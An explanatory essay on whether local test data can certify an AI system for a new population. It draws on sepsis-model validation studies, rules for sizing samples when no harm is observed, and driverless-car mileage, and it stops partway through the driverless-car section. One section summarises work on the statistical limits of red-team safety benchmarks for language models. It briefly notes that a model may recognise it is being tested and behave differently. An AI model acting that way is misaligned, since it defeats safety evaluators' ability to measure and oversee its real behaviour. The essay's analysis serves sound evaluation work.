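# Can Local Validation Data Certify an AI System for a New Population?

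## What would a local certificate claim, and why is a good result elsewhere not enough?

Local validation means testing a finished AI system, without changing it, on data from the population, places and conditions in which it will be used. Many hospitals buy software built from other hospitals' patient records, so they have good reason to run a local test, which can show whether the software works worse on their own patients. Whether such a test can also prove the software safe enough to use is a harder question, and the answer depends first on what the hospital wants to claim.

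Suppose a regional hospital is about to start using a vendor's model to detect sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in hospitals. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's records every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. The vendor has supplied good test results from three other hospitals. The target population is the adults this hospital will admit, together with the equipment and working habits they will encounter there. The managers fear that a patient's sepsis will go unnoticed and treatment will start late. If each admission counts as one use of the model, the harm rate is the share of admissions in which this happens.

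To estimate that rate, the hospital needs held-out data, which are cases not used to build, adjust or choose the model. A model always fits some chance features of the patients it was built on, so testing it on those same patients overstates its performance. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) calls a test internal when it concerns the population on which the developers built the model, and external when it uses a new set of patients. An external test is temporal if the new patients come from the same place at a different time, and geographic if they come from somewhere else.

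Local validation can fall under more than one of these labels. A test on local patients is geographic validation for the hospital that bought the model, while a test on next year's patients would be temporal validation for the hospital where the developers worked. The vendor's results from three other hospitals can be high-quality external validation and still include no local patients.

### The six parts of a certificate

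Suppose the hospital tests the sepsis model for six months and wants to state the result so that somebody else could check it. A certificate would state that a named version of the system, in a named population and period, causes a named harm at no more than a stated rate, with stated confidence. It might read: "Version 2.1, with its alert threshold at 15, leaves sepsis without an alert and without timely treatment in at most 1 of 500 adult admissions to this hospital between January and June, with 95% confidence." Here, 95% confidence means that the method used to calculate the maximum rate sets it too low at most one time in twenty.

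If any one part is missing, it becomes unclear what evidence would count against the claim. Without the version, the vendor can answer every bad result by pointing to a newer release. Without the population, nobody knows whose records to check, and results may differ considerably between intensive care and the emergency department. Without a maximum rate, the claim is as consistent with fifty late treatments as with one. Without a period, a critic who finds failures the following year cannot tell whether they refute the claim or fall outside it. The confidence level determines how much evidence the claim needs. Twenty admissions without a late treatment are still compatible with a true rate of one in ten, but twenty thousand are not.

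The certificate must also define the harm precisely. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, with its scores hidden from staff. They applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The definition common in research gave 5,832 cases, the one for public health surveillance 3,881, and one based on federal quality rules 2,366. Two auditors checking a promise about missed "sepsis" could therefore count honestly from identical records and still start from case totals that differ by a factor of about two and a half.

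### Accuracy, harm and benefit

A certificate of this kind makes a claim about harm. Published tests of sepsis models mostly measure accuracy, meaning whether patients who develop sepsis get higher scores than those who don't, and whether predicted risks match observed rates. A third claim is that patients do better with the model than without it. People often confuse these three claims, but each can be true while the others are false.

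An accurate model can do harm if staff come to rely on it and look less closely at patients who have not triggered an alert. A test on old records cannot detect this harm, because the staff in those records were not relying on the model. An accurate model can also fail to help patients, since alerts that nobody reads do not change treatment. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023.

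Mediocre accuracy does not rule out benefit. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of the first version of the sepsis model sold by the records company Epic Systems. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis covered 598 emergency patients. Staff received the model's alerts for 285 of them, and the researchers silenced the alerts for the other 313. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner, and Case Western Reserve University reports that they also had more days alive and out of hospital. This is the right design for a claim of benefit, because chance alone decided who got the alerts. But the trial took place in one emergency department, and a few hundred patients are too few to reveal much about a rare harm. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) argues that emergency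 departments should judge alerts by this sort of evidence, which shows whether care changes safely, rather than treat a higher accuracy score as the goal.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The same product is also the best-known case of a good result that did not hold up elsewhere. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's software, and hundreds of them had switched on the first version of its sepsis model before independent researchers had published much about it. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, also known as the c-statistic) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks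 are correct or how many alerts the staff will get.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and published the result in 2021. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. They compared the scores with a definition of sepsis close to the one federal agencies use and left out scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

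At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Alerts were correct 12% of the time, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. That figure assumes that staff respond only to a patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reported that the number would rise to 109 if they re-examined a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours. Only 183 of the sepsis cases the model flagged were in patients whom staff had not given antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is meant to help.

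Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true of the alert counts, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. The AUROC would not have changed, because it covers every threshold. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This is evidence about benefit and does not contradict a finding about accuracy.

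Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, criticized Epic's definition of sepsis, not its calculations. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. All three figures come from one model at one hospital, so a good part of the gap between Epic's result and Michigan's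 may come from different definitions of the harm rather than different patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, and each hospital tunes it on its own past records before use, which is a form of local adaptation. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using data from just after each one switched it on. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

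| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score needed | Patients without sepsis who got no alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site; on the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests of the second version at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were a fair guide to the average, though not to the spread. They would not have helped a hospital choose a threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The AUROC also does not reflect cases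 the model could not score. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases were left out of the test for that reason. Wong and colleagues did not study deaths or other outcomes.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025 and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. This split affects how to read *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. It found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models. That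 reply is reasonable, and it is also a good reason to state the version in the certificate.

### Why performance changes between populations

The mix of patients is the most obvious cause. A model separates patients more easily when some are plainly ill and others plainly well than when they resemble one another. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested 104 models of heart disease risk on new patients. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike. Such differences also exist within a single institution. Dutta and colleagues found that the second Epic model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

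Even if a model works equally well everywhere, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common the condition is. A model might raise an alarm for 80% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and raise none for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 10,000 patients include 1,000 who are ill. The model raises 800 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are correct. At a second hospital, where only 1% have the disease, the same number of patients produces 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 7.5% are correct. In general, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and disease frequency *p*, the share of correct alarms is *Se·p* / (*Se·p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)).

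The first hospital, however, misses more cases, 200 patients in 10,000 against only 20 at the second. A result from the first would therefore understate the problem of false alarms at the second and overstate that of missed disease. The same arithmetic applies to two of the systems in the table above. Emory had false alarms for 6% of patients without sepsis and Oregon for 12%, yet almost the same share of alerts was correct at both because sepsis was only about half as common at Emory.

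Differences in how hospitals measure and record things are less visible. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when its testers compared fractures and non-fractures from patients of similar age, sex and symptoms. It fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance, when they also matched the cases on factors such as scanner make and order priority. Much of the model's apparent skill came from how that hospital system handled its patients, so a hospital with other scanners could not rely on it. Clinicians also record information differently. In a study of ovarian tumours at 19 hospitals, the share of patients recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

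Working practices are the hardest to see from outside, because they affect the data without appearing as a variable. A blood culture order, for example, directly records a doctor's decision and only indirectly reflects the patient's condition. Practices also change over time, as do the patients doctors choose to treat. The effect can be seen with EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, in records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did; by the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its AUROC did not decline steadily over those ten years, but its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, failed. Van Calster and colleagues regard calibration as generally the more fragile of the two.

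### Can a model ever count as validated?

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever simply "validated". An external test covers only one place, one time and one group of patients. They see no scientific basis for rules such as calling a model validated once its AUROC passes 0.7. They also doubt that journals should require an external validation in every paper on a new model, because authors may then report the one site where the model did well. Good results at tens of sites would reassure them but would not guarantee good performance at the next. They advise running a local validation study before switching a model on, and considering monitoring it afterwards.

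Strictly, the argument also applies to local results, since data from last spring's patients are a snapshot too. A certificate withstands the argument only because it is limited to a stated population and period.

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, start from the same facts but worry about the opposite error, rejecting a useful system because it fails somewhere else. They imagine that hospital A builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. A study on later patients at hospital A shows that the model helps to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results. Hospital A has a programme to control antibiotic use, and hospital B does not. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using the model. They argue that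 requiring a system to work everywhere often produces systems that are mediocre everywhere, and that much of what predicts a patient's course is local practice.

This seems right about hospital A, but the sepsis case shows that local practice can make a model accurate yet useless, as when a high score mostly reflects a test the doctor has already ordered. Futoma and colleagues recognise this danger and want users to ask whether a system is right for the right reasons. They cite a data set in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because they had received more intensive care. A model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would do well in any validation at that hospital, but could seriously harm patients if the staff acted on it.

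Neither paper dismisses evidence from other places. Futoma and colleagues grant that only data from many centres can show that a model truly carries over to new institutions. Such data also show how much performance varies, which no single local test can do. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, deaths came to 0.65 of the number predicted, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new group of patients should fall, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. At the low end, the model predicts more than four times as many deaths as occur, and at the high end, little more than half. A hospital that knows this range knows how badly the average could mislead it, but it has to look at its own patients to learn where in the range it stands.

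*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, of which only 61% checked accuracy on local data and only 44% checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas made these checks less often than well-funded ones. The paper accepts that a single hospital may have too few cases of a rare condition for a meaningful test, and suggests that similar hospitals pool their data or use the system only for common conditions for which good evidence exists.

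## How many local cases does it take to rule out a rare harm?

A hospital can calculate before a test whether it will have enough patients. Suppose the managers testing the sepsis model hope to find no harms, where a harm is a patient with sepsis who received neither an alert nor timely treatment. They need to know how many admissions without a harm it would take to set an upper limit on the true harm rate.

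### From a clean record to an upper bound

If the true harm rate is *p*, a single admission passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*. If admissions are independent, meaning that harm in one doesn't change the chance of harm in another, then *n* admissions all pass without harm with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no harm is 90% for 10 admissions, 37% for 100, and just under 5% for 299.

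To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, the hospital needs a clean run so long that a system with that rate would produce it at most one time in twenty. It sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for *n*, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of that fraction is −2.996, and for small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Read the other way round, *n* cases without a harm give an upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. The upper confidence bound is the highest harm rate still compatible with the result at the chosen confidence level. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

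| Harm rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no harm among them | Time at a hospital with 10,000 eligible patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 16 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 30 years |

The sample certificate for the sepsis model, with its limit of 1 in 500, would require 1,497 admissions, or about eight weeks of data. For limits of 1 in 10,000 or lower, one hospital could not collect enough cases before most software versions are replaced. The same calculation applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of patients and much lower rates.

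Surgeons were slow to accept that a series with no serious injuries does not rule them out. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with these records ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series.

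The figures in the table are minimums, and a hospital that plans for exactly the minimum will probably fail its own test. Suppose it wants to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is half that, 1 in 2,000. The chance of seeing no harms in 2,995 admissions is then only 22%. For that chance to reach 80%, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 13,000.

If a harm turns up, the hospital can still bound the harm rate, usually with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which extends the same reasoning. The upper bound is the rate at which the observed number of harms or fewer would have a probability of 5%. For one harm, that means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05. Statisticians call the method exact because, as Scholz (2007) explains, the smallest probability that the one-sided bound covers the true rate equals the stated confidence level. After 2,995 admissions the bound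 is 0.10% with no harms, 0.16% with one and 0.21% with two. Certifying a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes 4,742 admissions if there is one harm and 6,294 if there are two. The hospital must decide in advance how many admissions to test and how many harms to allow. If it extends the test each time a harm appears, it gives an unsafe system repeated chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

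An upper bound is also easy to misuse as a forecast. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) say in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that some writers have wrongly used three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of harms in a future sample. Chance affects the second sample as well as the first. If four harms fall at random across two equal periods, there is a one in sixteen chance that all four fall in the second, so a hospital could see none this year and four next year without any change in the system.

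In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) raise the more basic objection that the rule of three ignores everything people knew beforehand. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, radiologists know from long use that a contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. But suppose the radiologists expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. Combining that belief with the data from the 167 patients lowers the 95% bound to 0.11%.

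This calculation is legitimate, and ignoring good prior evidence wastes information. But it is awkward for a local certificate, because the result depends heavily on the belief that the new thing will behave like the old one, and a hospital runs a local test because it doubts that. Even the old agent would have caused no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious figure can mislead when used in another calculation. One researcher's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using their best estimate of the test's false-alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder was 5.3%. Using the rule-of-three bound, it was only 1.8%, because assuming a higher false-alarm rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

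### Detecting that a system has got worse

A certificate only sets an upper limit on the rate of harm, but managers often want to know whether the model does more harm in their hospital than where the vendor tested it. That requires a comparison, which should be judged by its power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists.

Suppose harm occurs in 0.1% of admissions at the vendor's site and 0.2% at the new one. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the standard formula for the number of cases at each site is

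*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates, *n* is about 23,500 cases per site. It has to be this large because, even with that many cases, the expected counts are only about 24 harms at one site and 47 at the other, and both can vary by chance.

A hospital with 10,000 eligible patients a year would need more than two years of data, and so would the comparison site. If the harm rate had doubled, a comparison using one year of data from each site would detect the increase only about 45% of the time, so the more likely result would be "no significant difference."

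A hospital can also meet an absolute limit on harm when the model does more harm there than elsewhere. With six harms in 3,000 admissions, the observed rate is 0.2%, twice the rate elsewhere, but the upper bound is about 0.39%, so the hospital could truthfully certify a harm rate below 1 in 200. Which result matters depends on whether the managers have an absolute limit in mind or have promised that patients will be no worse off than before.

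### When the number of cases overstates the evidence

All these figures depend on the cases being independent, but hospital admissions are often related. In the first Michigan study of the Epic model, for example, some patients had more than one stay. Patients on the same ward also share nurses and equipment, and a faulty data feed could stop the alerts for all of them at once.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of cases in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. For 3,000 admissions in groups of 25 that share a care team, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 and the effective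 sample size is about 880. The bound after a clean test rises from 0.10% to 0.34%, and the hospital would need about 10,200 admissions to bring it back to 0.10%.

The correction is approximate because it describes how grouping affects the variance of an average rather than the chance of seeing no harm. The hospital also has to take *ρ* from older data or assume a cautious value, because a test without harms gives no information about how harms cluster.

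Unrecorded harm also increases the number of admissions needed. If staff record only half of all harms, a true harm rate of *p* appears as *p*/2, and the probability of a clean record over *n* admissions is (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes 5,990 admissions instead of 2,995. In general, the hospital divides the required number by the share of harms that staff record.

Half is a realistic share of harm events for a hospital to miss. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that staff often did not consider an event to be harm or had no standard practice of recording it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that investigators traced 299 harm events among 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people,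 and that hospitals had missed 49% of them. A 2012 report put the share missed at 86%. If the hospital missed that many, it would need about 21,400 admissions with no recorded harm to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

A missed case of sepsis seems especially likely to go unrecorded, because nobody files a report about an alert that did not appear. Clinicians could review every chart, or a random sample, to learn what share of harms the routine records contain. Without such a check, the hospital does not know what share to divide the required number of admissions by. If half the harms go unrecorded and admissions cluster as in the example above, the two corrections multiply, and ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 20,400 admissions, or two years.

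### How many cases an accuracy test needs

Researchers long relied on a rule of thumb for tests of accuracy. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large data set to test six published models and recommended at least 100 events (patients who have the outcome the model predicts), ideally 200 or more.

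Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, replaced the rule with a calculation for each model. The researcher decides how narrow the 95% confidence interval should be for each of four measures, calculates how many patients each measure requires, and uses the largest number. The measures are the AUROC, the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration slope and net benefit. The ratio shows whether predicted risks are right on average. The calibration slope shows whether they are right across the whole range. It is 1 when the spread of predictions is correct and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Net benefit counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones, weighted by how much a false alarm matters.

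The worked example is a model that predicts whether a mechanical heart valve will fail within about a year. In the model's development data, 1.8% of patients had a valve fail in that time.

| Measure | Target confidence interval | Patients needed | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected events | 0.62 to 1.62 | 909 | 16 |
| AUROC | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4,252 | 77 |
| Net benefit (maximum 1) | 0.24 to 0.44 | 6,443 | 116 |
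| Calibration slope | 0.9 to 1.1 | 9,835 | 177 |

Estimating the slope takes the most patients because it involves comparing people at low predicted risk with people at high predicted risk, and this model predicts a risk close to zero for nearly everyone. The information a patient adds depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now that patient's own risk. This product is 0.25 for someone with an even chance of valve failure, but only 0.003 for someone with a risk of 0.3%, which is roughly the risk at the model's average score, so thousands of patients add very little. A wider spread of predictions reduces the number of patients required. When Riley and colleagues assumed a wider spread that looked right by eye, the number fell to 4,555, but that spread implied an event rate of 5% rather than 1.8%.

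The ranking in the table also depends on the chosen intervals. The interval for the ratio of observed to expected events is five times as wide as the one for the slope. With equal precision for both, the ratio would need about 21,000 patients. If an interval of 0.85 to 1.15 were acceptable for the slope, about 4,400 patients would be enough for that measure, and net benefit would determine the sample size. Riley and colleagues nevertheless expect the slope to determine it in most cases. Either way, checking predicted risks takes more patients than checking how well the model ranks patients.

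A rule of 100 events is therefore too crude. At an event rate of 1.8%, 100 events means about 5,600 patients, little more than half the number in the example. The number of events needed also differs between models. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.2 wide takes 177 events for the heart valve model and about 530 for a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg. A model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital needs 918, according to Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*.

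For the COVID-19 model they settled on a looser target, which required 949 patients and 408 events. To see how a smaller test would perform, they simulated many test groups, assuming that the model's predictions were exactly right. With 100 events, the observed risk at a given predicted risk varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between groups over most of the range, compared with 5 to 15 points with 408 events. A hospital running the smaller test could easily reject a well-calibrated model or fail to detect a badly calibrated one. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, using a broader set of simulations in which even 200 events often left the calibration slope imprecise.

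### Kaur's limits for safety tests of language models

The zero-event formula also applies to cases other than patients. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to red-team tests, in which testers try to make a language model produce harmful output. Each case is a prompt, and a clean result means that no prompt produced a harmful response. Kaur claims to clarify what such tests can establish, not to offer new mathematics.

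The analysis compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, a worrying value *p* and an acceptable value *rp*, where *r* is a fraction. Kaur mostly uses *r* = 0.5, which makes the acceptable rate half the worrying one. A clean result on *n* prompts has a likelihood ratio of [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ, and the odds of the worrying hypothesis should be multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still put the probability of the higher rate at 44%. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower that probability to 7%.

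This measure is stricter than the rule of three. A run of 2,995 prompts with no harm satisfies the rule for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would produce such a run only 5% of the time. But a model with half that rate would produce one only 22% of the time, so the result favours the lower rate by about 4.5 to 1. That is useful but well short of the 19 to 1 that "95% confidence" might suggest. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 4,602 prompts with no harm.

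Rearranging the formula gives the harm rate below which a clean result is only weak evidence. If testers can run at most *N* independent prompts and want a clean result to multiply the odds by *τ* or less, the worrying rate must be at least about −ln *τ* / (*N*(1 − *r*)). If they can run 100,000 prompts and want only to halve the odds, this threshold is 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not say that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below the threshold, because nobody has measured those rates well. Whether a harm falls below it also depends on how harm is defined, since a stricter judge who counts borderline responses raises the rate.

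The choice of *τ* depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, should want those odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts when the worrying rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

Kaur concludes that, with 520 prompts, a clean result carries more evidence than a single observed harm whenever the worrying rate is above about 1 in 750. This is less surprising than it sounds, because at a rate of 1 in 100 testers would expect about five harms, and at 1 in 200 between two and three. Seeing only one harm would therefore also be evidence that the true rate is lower. As Kaur also notes, one reproduced failure is strong evidence if the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all, while a clean result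 hardly helps to answer it.

Kaur then audits eight test suites, five of which the text names.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance if it is 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 78% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 0.57% |
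| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, and none can rule out 1 in 1,000. Comparing models takes more prompts than bounding a single model's rate. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power would take 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test, while bounding one model's rate at 1% takes 299. The suites' power to detect that fall ranges from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench.

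Kaur's audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the harm rates. Kaur is less confident in the exact percentages than in the broad pattern. Not all the suites measure harm. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For those two, the bounds in the table show only what a harm test of the same size could establish.

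Related cases are also a problem in sets of prompts, since authors often write many variants of one template. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how the unit of counting can obscure a result. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal, so the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harms and an exact number of cases. None of the documents described how the cases were related.

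Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the worrying rate of harm is 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, so a high attack success rate alone does not make a good test. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the tester adapts each prompt to the last response.

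Both percentages are hard to obtain. The first requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and the second requires knowing how often the method succeeds against an acceptable model. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, results from the reference model will overstate how well the method works. Kaur also says the limits would change if someone showed that adaptive testing needs fewer trials for rare harms than the usual number, which is proportional to 1/*p*.

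The most important problem with a new population is that its cases may differ from the test cases. Kaur imagines a harm confined to one kind of case that is almost absent from the test distribution, *Q*, but makes up nearly all of the real distribution, *P*. Even a very large test can then come back clean while almost every real use ends in harm. For example, suppose a vendor tests a sepsis model on 300,000 admissions at hospitals that record temperature in Celsius, finds no harm, and correctly claims a rate below 1 in 100,000 there. The same model could still misread every patient at a hospital that records Fahrenheit.

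A clean result in one population therefore bounds the rate of harm in another only if some assumption links the two. For example, if each kind of case is equally dangerous in both populations, and no kind is more than five times as common in the new population as in the tested one, then the bound for the new population is five times the original, so 0.1% becomes 0.5%. This assumption is hard to verify, particularly for kinds of case that nobody thought to list.

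Kaur offers some evidence that the gap exists for language models. By two measures of text similarity, prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble the real attacks they are meant to imitate.

If the local cases are sampled at random, *Q* and *P* are the same, so the linking assumption is unnecessary. This holds for the population as a whole, but conclusions about a smaller group within it require enough cases from that group.

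## What did driverless cars show when they entered new cities?

A company that sends driverless cars into a new city is in much the same position as the hospital with the sepsis model. Its good results come from other streets and drivers, and the new city is a new target population. Harm from the cars is easier to count than harm from the sepsis model, because police record serious crashes and the cars log every mile. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, now serves enough American cities to show how long such a local test takes.

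Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for that fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before release through test driving.

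Driverless cars covered far more miles once they entered commercial service. According to Waymo's online safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, the total must have passed 275 million in July. Reaching that mileage is not enough to pass RAND's test, which also allows no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage still too low for a comparison. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes one death in Dallas that August.

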